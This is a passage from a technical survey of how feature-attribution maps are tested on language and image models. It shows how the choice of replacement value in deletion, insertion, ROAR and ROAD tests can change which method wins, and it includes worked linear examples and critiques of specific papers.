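| Input × gradient | 1.17 → 0.43 | 1.56 → 0.80 | 1.39 → 1.81 |
| Fisher Scope | 1.20 → 0.46 | 1.67 → 0.80 | 1.41 → 1.86 |
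| Temperature Scope | 0.99 → 0.48 | 1.66 → 0.81 | 1.55 → 2.24 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that their main result is robust because one of their maps is best or tied for best in all twelve combinations with padding. The new maps keep their lead on the Llama and Qwen models, but the replacement matters much more on Gemma. For translation with Gemma-3 4B, integrated gradients ranks first among the four maps with zero vectors and last with padding. It computes its scores from an all-zero reference, so it may have benefited when the test also used zeros, though it did not rank first with zero vectors on most other models.

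With Gemma-3 1B, the maps tie when padding replaces the removed words. Removing words in random order also scores 0.63, nearly four fifths of the best score, so most of the fall came from the padding itself. With zero vectors instead, integrated gradients is far behind on this model, so the comparison between maps depends on the replacement value.

Liu and colleagues avoided the tokens that mark the start or end of a text because these can act as attention sinks, which attract a large share of attention regardless of context. They could not do this entirely for Qwen, which uses one token for both padding and the end of a text. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) overwrites whole sentences of the prompt with end-of-sequence tokens, so attention sinks may affect its scores.

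Other recent tests remove inputs in different ways. *DMDIntel* (2026) inserts whitespace, *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) uses padding for words and blur for images, and *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (2025) blocks attention so that the tokens' positions don't change. Scores are not comparable across these papers, even where the measure has the same name.

#### Rewriting by a second model

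The rewritten sentences in the Gemma-2b experiment come from a test that Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh designed to avoid placeholders. They hide the 10 per cent of tokens that a map ranks highest and have a second model fill the gaps, telling it which label to aim for. If the classifier's label does not change, they hide another 10 per cent, up to half of the text. A map is rated better if fewer tokens have to be replaced to change the label.

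On SST-2 with the fine-tuned classifier, the editor Pythia-1.4B had to change 33.5 per cent of the tokens on average when following gradient maps, 44.6 per cent in random order and 45.7 per cent when following integrated gradients. With the instruction-following model, it had to change 40.8 per cent when following the best map and 44.8 per cent in random order. On news articles, no map consistently beat random order for that model. The ranking of the maps was similar for all three editors, while the older replacement methods gave different rankings on the instruction-following model.

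Agreement among editors is useful, but this test differs from deletion because the editor adds evidence for another label as well as removing evidence for the original one. In "The film is very good", it could change "very" to "not" and reverse the prediction, although "very" contributed little to the original output. A map can therefore score well by marking good places for an edit. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh warn that an editor may exploit the classifier's shortcuts, and they tested only classification.

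Realistic rewrites can also test what a model writes about its own reasoning. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) uses an auxiliary language model to change one concept in a question, then checks whether the concepts that affect the answer appear in the explanation. On one medical question, two models' explanations often left out the patient's mental state on arrival, although it had a relatively large effect on their answers. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) criticises changing one concept at a time because this misses interactions between concepts and can make related facts contradict each other. For example, changing a patient's age from 70 to 7 would create a contradiction if the text still described the patient as "retired".

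A milder rewrite replaces a word with a synonym, as *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models* (2025) does in its example. This works even when the experimenter can't access the model's internals. But replacing "wonderful" with "marvellous" keeps most of the evidence, so if the output changes little, the exact wording doesn't matter but the meaning still might.

#### Answers from memory

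Even a perfect replacement can't remove what a large language model learned in training. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) tested explanations of generated biographies by removing the selected source sentences. Removing them had a limited effect for every method, because the models could write plausible text from memory. If a prompt states that Paris is the capital of France and then asks for the capital, deleting the statement will hardly change the answer, whether or not the model used it.

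Telling the model about the gaps can reduce guessing. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) uses prompts that define a marker as standing for redacted words and allow "unknown" as an answer. This gives the placeholder a stated meaning, which a MASK token lacks in a model that never trained with one. The instruction also changes the task, so the experimenter should use the same prompt with the complete text and compare the two answers.

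## Natural images: how the replacement value changes which method wins

Researchers often use deletion and insertion tests to decide which attribution method is best. Photographs have no known empty value like black in MNIST, so experimenters choose among many replacements. Their choice can change which method wins, even in a linear model.

### A linear model with three best orders

Suppose a model has three features, A, B and C, each between 0 and 1, and computes

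score = 1 × A + 3 × B + 2 × C

With A = 0.9, B = 0.6 and C = 0.2, the score is 3.1. An experimenter could set each feature to black (0), use range resampling with uniform draws, or add a uniform draw between 0 and 1 to the original value. The score changes on average by the feature's weight w times the average change in its value x, which is w × (0 − x) for black, w × (0.5 − x) for range resampling and w × 0.5 for added noise.

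| Feature | Weight | Value | Change with black | Average change with range resampling | Average change with added noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.9 | −0.9 | −0.4 | +0.5 |
| B | 3 | 0.6 | −1.8 | −0.3 | +1.5 |
| C | 2 | 0.2 | −0.4 | +0.6 | +1.0 |

A feature stays replaced for the rest of the test. The first replacement therefore affects all three steps of the deletion curve, the next one affects two steps, and the last affects one:

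deletion = 3.1 + (1/3) × [3 × (first change) + 2 × (second change) + 1 × (third change)]

The deletion score is lowest when the most negative change comes first, so the best order is B, A, C with black and A, B, C with range resampling. With added noise, the best order is A, C, B, because adding noise to any feature raises the model's score and the largest rise should come last.

| Order | Deletion score with black | With range resampling | With added noise |
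|---|---|---|---|
| B, A, C | 0.57 | 2.73 | 5.27 |
| A, B, C | 0.87 | 2.70 | 4.93 |
| A, C, B | 1.33 | 3.00 | 4.77 |
| B, C, A | 0.73 | 3.07 | 5.43 |

The last row shows the order given by the plain gradient, which depends only on the weights. This order is not the best in any column, and with added noise it is the worst of the six possible orders.

The effect of masking feature C even changes sign. Painting it black lowers the score by 0.4, but a random value raises the score by 0.6 on average, because the feature's original value of 0.2 is low. Sarpong and Commey cite a similar result for integrated gradients, where a zero reference and a mean reference can give opposite signs for most features of the same input. They consider this a failure only if the researcher doesn't state the reference or presents the result as the one correct attribution. Researchers make a similar mistake when they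 benchmark methods with one replacement value and then call one method the best overall.

### Checking the proofs for zero and for added noise

In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues prove a general version of the result for black. If the replacement is zero and the model is linear, the best deletion order sorts the features by weight times value. Four methods produce this order: gradient × input, integrated gradients, occlusion (which scores a feature by the fall in output when only that feature is replaced) and RISE (which averages the output over random masks that keep the feature). The last three need a replacement value of their own, which the proof also sets to zero. In the example, RISE ranks B first (2.45), then A (2.00) and C (1.75).

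Their other proposition concerns added uniform noise. It states that the plain gradient and SmoothGrad, which both sort a linear model's features from the highest weight to the lowest, minimise the deletion score. In the version posted in December 2025, the last step of the proof is wrong. For d features, the average deletion score is

deletion = f(x) + (1/d) × the sum, for i = 1 to d, of (d − i + 1) × 0.5 × (weight of the i-th feature replaced)

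The multiplier d − i + 1 is largest for the first feature, so the sum is smallest when the lowest weight comes first. The order in the proposition maximises the deletion score instead, giving 5.43 in the example, compared with 4.77 for the best order.

The proposition would be correct if the noise had a mean of −0.5. If the mean were 0, every order would have the same average score, and large weights would stand out only if the test recorded the average squared change in the output instead of the fall.

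The proposition also doesn't describe the experiments in the same paper, which replace the pixel with uniform noise instead of adding noise to it. This is range resampling with a range of 0 to 1, and the best order is by w × (x − 0.5). In general, neither the plain gradient nor gradient × input gives this order.

The main conclusion still holds after the correction, because the best order for the same model and input still differs between zero and added noise. It also holds for insertion. Restoring a feature reverses the change that replacing it made, so in a linear model the order with the lowest deletion score also has the highest insertion score.

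### Eleven replacement values on ImageNet

Picard and colleagues then tested attribution methods on a ResNet50, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, which contains photographs in 1,000 classes. They computed 14,000 explanations and scored them with 11 replacement values. Two of these values use the Fourier transform, which describes an image as a sum of wave patterns, each with a strength and a position.

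| Group | Replacement values |
|---|---|
| Noise | Uniform draws between 0 and 1; Gaussian draws |
| One colour | Zero; a random colour; the dataset's mean colour; the dataset's median colour |
| Taken from the image | The image's mean colour; pixels shuffled across the whole image; pixels shuffled within a small area |
| Wave patterns | The image with the strengths of its patterns shuffled; the image with their positions shuffled |

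The deletion rankings changed greatly with the replacement value, while the insertion rankings changed much less. On a vision transformer, with nine replacement values and 6,000 explanations, the deletion rankings were just as unstable and the insertion rankings were slightly unstable.

In the linear calculation, insertion is as sensitive to the replacement value as deletion, so its steadiness on a real network needs another explanation. To look for one, Picard and colleagues measured how far the network's internal representation of each partly replaced image was from that of the nearest training example. On average, 80 per cent of the insertion score came from out-of-distribution images, whereas most of the deletion score came from in-distribution ones. They conclude that insertion mainly measures how the network handles out-of-distribution images, and that its steady rankings are not a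 sign of reliability.

Some of this contrast follows from how the two scores work. In a deletion test, a good map makes the output collapse early, so most of the area under the curve comes from nearly intact images. In an insertion test, it makes the output rise early, so much of the area comes from images that are still mostly artificial. The 80 per cent figure therefore shows where the score accumulates, but it doesn't prove that unfamiliar images keep the rankings steady. Re-ranking the methods using only the familiar part of each insertion curve would test this.

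### Removing evidence while keeping the image familiar

Picard and colleagues argue that a good replacement value should remove the evidence in the masked area and keep the image familiar to the network. None of the 11 values did both, because those that lowered the class scores faster also made the images unfamiliar faster.

A plain or noisy area that looks blank to a person can still contain evidence for a network. Picard and colleagues tested eight of the replacements by giving the ResNet50 images made entirely of each one. For some of them, the network predicted a class with high confidence.

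Hsieh, Fang and Wei (2026), in *AIM*, describe the same conflict and propose replacing features adversarially instead.

*DocXEval* (2026), an evaluation of explanations for models that read documents, resolves the conflict by choosing the replacement that changes the model's output least. The reasoning is that every replacement removes information, so a larger change is more likely to come from unfamiliar inputs. However, some replacements remove much more information than others, and the rule would favour leaving the original pixels in place over any of them. The rule can identify disruptive replacements but can't show that the remaining ones remove the evidence.

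### An image that is empty for one network

Picard and colleagues propose generating a separate replacement image for each network. They search for the image x that minimises

‖h(x)‖²

where h(x) is the list of values that the network passes to its last layer. If all of these values are 0, the class scores consist only of the constants that the last layer adds, which are the same for every input. To keep the image from looking like arbitrary noise, the search fixes the strengths of the wave patterns at the dataset's average and adjusts only their positions.

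They made such images for nine networks trained on ImageNet, and the images looked very different from one another. They report that these replacements removed more information than the standard values did and kept the masked images closer to the training data. Generated image content may restore the hidden evidence, but these replacements can't, because they don't depend on the photograph being tested.

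Picard and colleagues acknowledge that the search may not find the best image. Even a perfect result would not make the network neutral between classes if the last layer's constants differ. The result also applies only to the complete replacement image. During a deletion test, parts of it lie next to parts of the photograph, and the network may respond to the edges between them.

The comparison with other replacement values also favours the new image by design. The network computes its class scores from h(x), so minimising h(x) lowers them almost automatically. The measure of familiarity also uses h(x). If every value in h(x) is 0 for the new image, its distance to the nearest training example is the smallest norm of h(x) in the training set. The better trade-off therefore partly confirms that the search worked. It is not evidence that the new image ranks attribution methods more accurately,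 which would need a test where the correct ranking is known.

Using a separate replacement image for each network also makes it harder to compare networks, such as an ordinary one and one that had saliency guided training. Their deletion scores would reflect different replacement images as well as different networks and maps.

### Combining both removal orders

Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024), in *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, keep ordinary replacement values but run the deletion test in both directions, once with the most important features first and once with the least important first. They divided each image into patches and built 40 set-ups from five replacements, four numbers of patches (25, 100, 500 and 5,000) and two ResNet50 networks that had the same architecture but different training. The replacements were:

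- the dataset's mean colour
- pixels from a random training photograph
- a single colour drawn from the image
- a filling calculated from the surrounding pixels
- generated content

Blücher and colleagues used 100 ImageNet photographs to rank six attribution methods and a random order. Across the 40 set-ups, removing the most important patches first gave 17 different rankings, and removing the least important first gave 23. One of their examples compares integrated gradients, the plain gradient and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output back through the network and divides it among the inputs. With pixels from training photographs as replacements, integrated gradients came first of the three when the most important patches were removed first, and last when the least important were. Generated content reversed these results. The researchers point out that someone who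 wanted to promote a method could pick the set-up that suited it.

#### Random order as a measure of the replacement

Let R be the area under the curve when patches are replaced in random order. R is high if the network still recognises the original class after many patches have been replaced, and Blücher and colleagues take a high R as a sign of a reliable replacement. A replacement that hid nothing would score highest by this measure, as it would by the rule in *DocXEval*.

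R varied most with the replacement value. The typical spread was 0.188 across replacements, 0.074 across numbers of patches, 0.055 across networks and 0.037 across patch shapes. When patches of mean colour hid much of the image, the other ResNet50 still predicted the right class with confidence, but the standard one did not. Blücher and colleagues attribute this to the other network's training on heavily altered images, from which it learned to ignore blank patches.

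With replacements that gave a low R, a random order consistently beat established attribution methods in both directions. A low R is therefore a useful warning sign, although a high R doesn't show that the evidence is gone.

#### How the combined score works

Let M be the area when the most important patches go first and L the area when the least important go first. A good map has a low M and a high L. (The preprint's first definition has these labels the wrong way round, but its later formulas are correct.) Each area can be compared with random order, and adding the two gains cancels R:

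combined score = (R − M) + (L − R) = L − M

If a harsh replacement gives an R of 0.2, the gain from M can't exceed 0.2, while the gain from L can reach 0.8. If a gentle replacement gives an R of 0.7, these limits are 0.7 and 0.3. The combined score, which Blücher and colleagues call the symmetric relevance gain, has a limit of 1 in both cases.

With this score, the 40 set-ups gave only 7 different rankings, and the disagreements involved neighbouring or low-ranked methods. The standard deviation of LRP's gain over random order was about 0.02, compared with about 0.11 for either direction alone.

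Cancelling R doesn't remove every effect of the replacement value, because M and L still depend on it. In the linear model with black, the deletion scores of any order and its reverse add up to 2.07. L is therefore 2.07 − M, and the combined score is 2.07 − 2M, which ranks the orders exactly as M alone does. The same argument applies with added noise, where the total is 10.2. The combined score still favours B, A, C with black and A, C, B with added noise. Any improvement on a real network must therefore come from its nonlinear behaviour, so only experiments can show how far it extends.

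### Why the two papers disagree

Picard and colleagues tried the combined score on their own explanations and found that the rankings still depended on the replacement value. The two experiments differed in several ways.

| | Blücher and colleagues | *Back to the Baseline* |
|---|---|---|
| Data | 100 photographs | 14,000 explanations |
| Networks | Two ResNet50s with different training | One ResNet50 |
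| Attribution methods | 6, plus random order | 12 |
| Replacement values | 5 | 10 |
| Reported result | 7 rankings, down from 17 and 23 | Rankings as unstable as for deletion and insertion |

The results are hard to compare because Blücher and colleagues count distinct rankings, whereas Picard and colleagues show theirs in a graph without counting them. The claim that the combined score is as unstable as deletion and insertion is also unclear, because their main experiment found insertion much steadier than deletion. Seven entries can be ranked in 5,040 orders and twelve in about 479 million, so a longer list also gives nearly equal methods many more chances to swap places. Measuring how far each method moves in the ranking would be fairer than counting distinct rankings.

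Picard and colleagues say the disagreement arises because Blücher and colleagues did not test replacements that remove a lot of information. Whether that is true depends on how one measures removal. Blücher and colleagues track the probability of the original class, which fell steeply when pixels from other photographs replaced the masked ones. But those pixels can contain evidence for other classes, so the overall strength of the class scores, which Picard and colleagues measure, may fall much less. The two papers could therefore disagree about how much information the same replacement removes.

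The combined score made rankings steadier across the five replacements that Blücher and colleagues tried, but this result did not fully carry over to a wider set. Nobody appears to have published a replication in 2026 that runs both sets of methods and replacements under the same conditions.

### Insertion minus deletion in recent papers

The combined score is nearly the same as insertion minus deletion, which many papers already report. Gevaert and colleagues show that insertion amounts to deletion in reverse order, so the two measures are identical if both tests use the same replacement value and cover every feature. Petsiuk and colleagues use blur for insertion and a constant colour for deletion, so their two random-order areas differ and don't cancel.

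*Learn to Rank* (2026) and *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) both report the difference between the areas under the insertion and deletion curves. The second paper repeats the measurement with two replacement values because earlier work found the curves sensitive to such settings.

Testing a method only on insertion or only on deletion can be very misleading. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (Myana, Jha and Wu, 2026) compares six methods on ImageNet with MobileNetV4. Guided integrated gradients, which changes low-gradient pixels first on its way from the reference to the image, came second on insertion (0.356) and last on deletion (0.563, where lower is better). Subtracting the deletion score from the insertion score puts it third.

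Nielsen, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023), in *EvalAttAI*, also found that deletion and insertion gave contradictory results. They proposed a test without any replacement value, which adds a scaled copy of the saliency map to the image and measures how far accuracy falls. This avoids large blank areas but favours the gradient, because in a linear model the gradient changes the score most among all maps of the same overall length. Nielsen and colleagues expected the plain gradient to be the most faithful method, and it performed best in their test.

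### Maps that share the test's replacement value

Maps of images, like the text maps that Pham and colleagues compared, score better when the test uses the same replacement value that was used to compute them. Blücher and colleagues computed Shapley values, which average a patch's effect over many combinations of other patches, using different replacements. When the test filled masked patches from the surrounding pixels, Shapley values based on the same filling had a combined score of 0.47, compared with 0.40 for those based on the mean colour. Both scores were higher than LRP's 0.35, so Shapley values beat LRP in this test even without a matching replacement.

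*Path Choice Matters for Clear Attribution in Path Methods* (2024) reports a similar effect for its own method. Changing the method's reference had little effect on how the maps looked but significantly changed their deletion and insertion scores. The best scores came from combining black and blurred references, the same pair the tests used.

Changing the baseline inside a method can also change which method wins, even when the test stays the same. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) compares three methods on 500 ImageNet photographs. It varies the baseline, which appears to be the one inside each method. The table gives insertion minus deletion, where higher is better.

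| Method | Zero reference | Mean-colour reference | Blurred reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.156 | 0.272 | 0.304 |
| Guided integrated gradients | 0.254 | 0.332 | 0.288 |
| Spectral integrated gradients | 0.345 | 0.325 | 0.314 |

The new spectral method scores highest when masked pixels are replaced with zero or blurred values, but guided integrated gradients scores highest when they are replaced with the mean colour. The spectral method scores more than twice as high as ordinary integrated gradients with zero, but the two have almost the same score with blur. Testing with zero alone would therefore have made the spectral method's advantage look much larger than it is with the other two replacements.

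This matters for one of the largest recent comparisons, *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?* (Kavak and Wachinger, 2026). It evaluated 15 methods on three image datasets with two networks, always filling masked pixels with the dataset's mean colour. The best method overall was a version of integrated gradients that averages over 16 random-noise references. Its average deletion score was 0.090, against 0.264 for integrated gradients with a black reference, and its insertion score was 0.458, against 0.277.

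The noise averages to mid-grey, which is close to the mean colour of ordinary photographs, so the winning method's reference roughly matches the test's replacement. In the linear example, integrated gradients with a mid-grey reference orders the features A, B, C, which is best when the test also uses mid-grey. With a black reference it orders them B, A, C, which is best when the test uses black. Rerunning the test with black as the replacement would show how much of the gap comes from this match.

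The match can't explain the whole result, because the noise-based method also did better on measures that don't replace any pixels. Its highest-scoring pixel fell on the object in 85 per cent of images, compared with 71 per cent for the black reference, and its maps changed more when Kavak and Wachinger asked for an explanation of a different class. The match is also less of a problem for their main finding, that curved paths from a generative model gave no consistent advantage over straight lines, because both paths in that comparison started from the same reference.

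The replacement value can also reverse comparisons between networks. In *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*, Jia, Zhao and Li (2026) studied classifiers that recognise defect patterns on semiconductor wafers, and paired each network with an explanation method suited to it. With zeros as the replacement, a small vision transformer explained by its attention weights had a deletion score of 0.211, while three other networks, explained by Grad-CAM, which uses gradients in a late layer, scored between 0.432 and 0.525. The order reversed with blur.

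The effect may be this large partly because wafer maps differ from photographs. Each pixel in a wafer map stands for background, a working chip or a defective chip, so blurring creates intermediate values that no real wafer map contains. Jia and colleagues conclude that a deletion score describes the combination of network, explanation method and replacement value rather than the explanation method alone.

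## Retraining on masked images, and what the mask's shape gives away

Grey squares are unfamiliar only to a network that has never trained on them. The remove-and-retrain test, ROAR, therefore masks both the training and test images and trains a new network on the masked training images. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues introduced it in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. They argue that a replacement value is uninformative only if the network has learned to treat it as uninformative. But a network that trains on masked images can also learn from the shape of the masked area.

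### The procedure and its results

ROAR has four steps:

1. Train a network and compute a saliency map for every training and test image.
2. In each image, replace the highest-ranked share of the pixels with the mean of each colour channel.
3. Train a new network of the same design from scratch on the masked training images.
4. Measure its accuracy on the masked test images.

A larger fall in accuracy indicates a better map. Hooker and colleagues tested 18 ways of computing maps on ImageNet and two smaller sets of photographs, one of birds and one of food. They masked between 10 and 90 per cent of the pixels and trained five networks for each combination.

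The random-order control in "A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks" gives the clearest reason to retrain. With 90 per cent of the pixels replaced at random, the original network classified 0.5 per cent of the ImageNet photographs correctly. A retrained network classified 63.5 per cent correctly, compared with 76.7 per cent on complete photographs. Most of the original network's drop in accuracy therefore came from the unfamiliarity of the altered images, since they still held enough information for a retrained network to classify most of them.

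Surprisingly, the maps from plain gradients, integrated gradients, guided backpropagation (a variant of the gradient) and SmoothGrad all did worse than random order. Only two methods clearly beat it: SmoothGrad-Squared, which squares the noisy gradients before averaging them, and VarGrad, which takes their variance.

### Information in the data or reasons of the network

Suppose an image contains the same clue once in the top half and once in the bottom, and the original network uses only the top one. A correct map ranks the top clue first. When ROAR replaces that clue, the new network learns to use the bottom one, and accuracy doesn't fall. A map that ranked a patch of empty sky first would get the same score. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest measuring at several masking levels, since accuracy should drop sharply once the last copy of a clue is gone. That would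 reveal the redundancy, but not which copy the original network used.

The test can also score a map that ignores the network above a correct one. Song, Cha and Seo prove this in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* with two random binary features, where the label is a copy of the first and the second is irrelevant. If some networks rely on the first feature and others on the second, a correct map marks whichever feature its network uses. For the networks that use the second, masking that feature leaves the first in place, so the retrained network can still predict the label. A map that always marks the first feature gets a better score, although it contains no information about any network.

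Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme*, identify another cause of the poor results, which they call the Sign issue. Many maps give negative scores to features that count against the predicted class. ROAR replaces the highest scores first, so it replaces these features last, though they can be highly informative about the class.

A saliency map can even give a feature a negative score when the feature supports the right class. Suppose a classifier has only the classes "cat" and "dog", and would score them equally for a photograph of a cat if the fur were missing. Fur adds 0.5 to the score for "cat" and 2 to the score for "dog". The probability of "cat" then falls from 0.50 to 0.18, so a map of that probability gives the fur a negative score. ROAR would therefore leave the fur in place for the new network to use.

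The remedy is to rank features by absolute value. In an example from Cai and colleagues with 90 per cent of the features removed, this brought the accuracy for integrated gradients to 6 per cent below that of random order. The original ROAR results support this. Squaring a map before ranking also discards the signs, and the squared versions of the three basic maps did slightly better than random. Signs therefore explain part of the poor results, but not the much larger lead of SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad.

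ROAR controls for distribution shift, which is why Sarpong and Commey still count it among the more defensible tests. But it fails in the two-clue example even though no distribution shift remains there. A large fall in accuracy after retraining shows that the map found pixels that matter for the task, but we can conclude little about the map from a small fall.

### Class information leakage

Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, describe a further problem with an example. The task is to decide whether an object is on the left or the right of an image. A perfect map marks the object, so ROAR masks it. The retrained network can't see the object, but it can identify the side from the mask's position. It therefore gets every answer right, and ROAR gives the map the worst possible score.

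They call this class information leakage, and analyse it with mutual information, which measures in bits how much one quantity reveals about another. Let C be the class, M the mask and x′ the image after replacement. Then

I(x′; C) = I(C; x′ | M) + I(C; M) − I(C; M | x′)

The left-hand side is what the masked image reveals about the class, and it limits the accuracy of any retrained network. With two equally common classes and half a bit of information, for example, the best possible accuracy is between 75 and 89 per cent. The three terms on the right are:

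- **Feature information**, which is what the masked image adds for someone who already knows the mask. The test is meant to measure this.
- **Mask information**, which is what the mask alone reveals about the class.
- **The mitigator**, which is what the mask would add for someone who already has the masked image.

In the left-or-right task, the class carries one bit of information and the mask reveals all of it, so the mask information is 1 and the feature information is 0. The replacement value affects the leak only through how well it hides the mask. If the paint is visible, the image already reveals the mask, so the mitigator is 0 and the outcome is 0 + 1 − 0 = 1 bit. If the replacement blends in so well that nobody can tell which side it is on, the mitigator is 1 and the outcome is 0, as it should be.

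To measure the leak on real images, Rong and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 masks alone, with no pixel values. It reached almost 80 per cent accuracy with masks from SmoothGrad applied to integrated gradients, against 85 per cent for a network trained on the full images. A second small network could identify almost perfectly which pixels had been replaced with a constant. A network retrained on the masked images could therefore recover the mask and use its shape to predict the class.

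Some of that 80 per cent is ordinary visual evidence, since a mask over an aeroplane has the outline of an aeroplane. Some may come from the original network, whose gradients depend on the class being explained and can leave a pattern typical of that class. Both are a problem for ROAR, because the pixels that the experimenter meant to remove still carry information about the class.

Leakage also occurs with text. Recursive ROAR, a version of ROAR for text, recomputes the saliency map after each round of masking. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* attributes the method's unstable curves to leakage of the correct label.

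### Filling a pixel from its neighbours

To hide the mask, Rong and colleagues fill each missing pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbours. The four direct neighbours have a weight of 1/6 each and the four diagonal ones 1/12 each, so the weights add up to 1:

new value = (1/6) × (sum of direct neighbours) + (1/12) × (sum of diagonal neighbours) + noise

Suppose an image shows a black horizontal line, one pixel thick, on white paper, with black as 0 and white as 1. If one pixel of the line is missing, its left and right neighbours are 0 and the other six are 1. Their weighted average is 2/6 + 4/12 = 0.67, so filling in the pixel with this value leaves a light grey gap in the line. If the missing pixel is white and surrounded by white, the average is 1, which is its original value.

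Rong and colleagues' method, noisy linear imputation, fills in missing pixels using equations that relate each one to its neighbours. When neighbouring pixels are both missing, each appears in the other's equation, so the method solves all the equations together. It also adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, which stops a network from detecting filled pixels by checking the formula. Their test ROAD (remove and debias) uses this method with the original network, without retraining.

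They judged the method by whether different versions of the test ranked eight attribution methods in the same order. A rank correlation of 1 means identical rankings, 0 means no relation and −1 means opposite rankings. The table also includes their results for GAIN, a generative model, and for Food-101, a set of larger photographs.

| Rankings compared | CIFAR-10: constant | CIFAR-10: interpolated | CIFAR-10: generated | Food-101: constant | Food-101: interpolated | Food-101: generated |
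|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most against least important first, with retraining | −0.01 | 0.61 | 0.32 | −0.26 | 0.26 | 0.32 |
| Most against least important first, without retraining | 0.01 | 0.58 | −0.07 | 0.32 | −0.03 | −0.44 |
| With against without retraining, most important first | 0.15 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.12 | 0.81 | 0.67 |
| With against without retraining, least important first | 0.09 | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.81 | 0.54 |

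The bottom two rows show the strongest result, which is that retraining hardly changes the ranking on either dataset when the replacement values are interpolated. The experimenter can therefore skip retraining. Testing one attribution method on CIFAR-10 took 3,903 seconds with ROAR and 33 seconds with ROAD.

Interpolation has a less consistent effect on the agreement between removal orders. Without retraining, as in ROAD, it raised agreement from 0.01 to 0.58 on CIFAR-10 but lowered it from 0.32 to −0.03 on Food-101. Rong and colleagues point out that the Food-101 curves are close together, so small differences can change the ranking. They add that the two orders may measure different abilities.

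They also suggest that leakage caused much of the original inconsistency, but their own CIFAR-10 results make this doubtful. Generated values hid the mask better than interpolated ones, yet the two removal orders agreed less with generated values. Interpolation also helped about as much without retraining as with it, although a network that never trained on masked images had no chance to learn what the masks mean. Interpolated images are smoother and more familiar to the network than images with constant patches, which could explain both results.

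Recent papers use ROAD in different forms. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) applies noisy linear imputation in both removal orders. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* uses ROAD to avoid leakage, but with a "fixed imputer". If this means a constant value, as "fixed" does in the original ROAD paper, the test omits the noisy linear imputation that hides the mask.

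### Whether random values hide the mask

Saliency guided training replaces masked image pixels by range resampling, which hides a single pixel fairly well but a patch badly. If the surrounding pixels are all mid-grey (0.5), a uniform draw between 0 and 1 falls within 0.1 of that shade one time in five, but all nine pixels of a 3 by 3 patch do so only about once in two million times. On MNIST, even a single replaced pixel is usually easy to detect, because a grey dot in the black background is almost certainly a replacement.

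Agarwal and Nguyen (2019), in *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models*, fill the area of a bird in a photograph with random noise, and the bird's silhouette is still clearly visible. Rong and colleagues did not test their mask detector on pixels filled with uniform random values, but it would probably find such pixels easily wherever they are close together.

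This matters for saliency guided training because the network trains on its own masks. If the low-gradient pixels surround the object, the speckle leaves a clean area in the shape of the object. The network could then keep its output stable by recognising that shape, which would lower the penalty without reducing the network's reliance on the background. Training a second network on the masks alone, as Rong and colleagues did, would show how much class information the masks contain.

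### Whether interpolation restores the evidence

Interpolation computes the new values from the visible pixels, the mask and random noise, so it can't add evidence about the class. But the original network can use the existing evidence only if the image looks like its training data, and interpolation produces such an image.

The CIFAR-10 accuracies for the same SmoothGrad maps show the difference. The network classified 84.5 per cent of complete images correctly.

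| Top-ranked pixels replaced | Retrained: constant (%) | Retrained: interpolated (%) | Not retrained: constant (%) | Not retrained: interpolated (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 74.9 | 69.7 | 44.1 | 67.7 |
| 50 per cent | 75.0 | 67.5 | 14.7 | 45.6 |

When the masked pixels were filled with a constant, the retrained network was equally accurate with 10 or 50 per cent of the pixels missing, as one would expect if it was using the mask's shape. Interpolation lowered its accuracy by 5 to 7 points but raised the original network's by up to 31 points. Part of that rise comes from removing an artefact of the constant fill, and part from restoring information that the test was supposed to remove.

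How much evidence interpolation restores depends on which pixels the map marks. On CIFAR-10, the correlation between a pixel and its direct neighbour is 0.89. If a map marks scattered pixels in a smooth area, interpolation puts back nearly the same values and the network's output barely changes, even if the network relied on those pixels. If the map marks one solid block, interpolation can use only the pixels around its edge, and the details inside are lost. ROAD therefore favours maps with large connected regions.

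Song and colleagues found this preference in both tests. They first compared two kinds of random mask in ROAR on CUB-200, a set of bird photographs. When scattered pixels covering half the image were masked, the retrained network was right 71 per cent of the time, compared with 28 per cent for a single random rectangle of the same area. The rectangle would therefore score far higher in ROAR, although neither mask depends on the network.

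They then blurred real saliency maps before ranking the pixels. Blurring uses only the map, so it can't add information about the network, but it improved the score in 76 of 81 comparisons with ROAR and 78 of 81 with ROAD. A smoother map's better score may sometimes be justified, since averaging can cancel noise that had spoiled the ranking, but this doesn't justify the rectangle's score. The rectangle's result may also help explain why SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad won the original ROAR comparison. Hooker and colleagues observed that these two methods tended to remove whole objects, while the others removed scattered pixels.

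Song and colleagues recommend reporting each map's smoothness alongside its score. A random-order control made of blocks about as large as the map's regions would be more informative, because it would show the score that shape alone achieves.

### Generative infilling and the husky on snow

A generative model can fill larger holes convincingly. In *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation*, Chang, Creager and colleagues (2018) proposed measuring how the output changes when plausible content replaces a region. Their method, FIDO, learns a masking probability for each pixel and searches for the smallest region that preserves the classifier's answer when a generative model fills in the rest.

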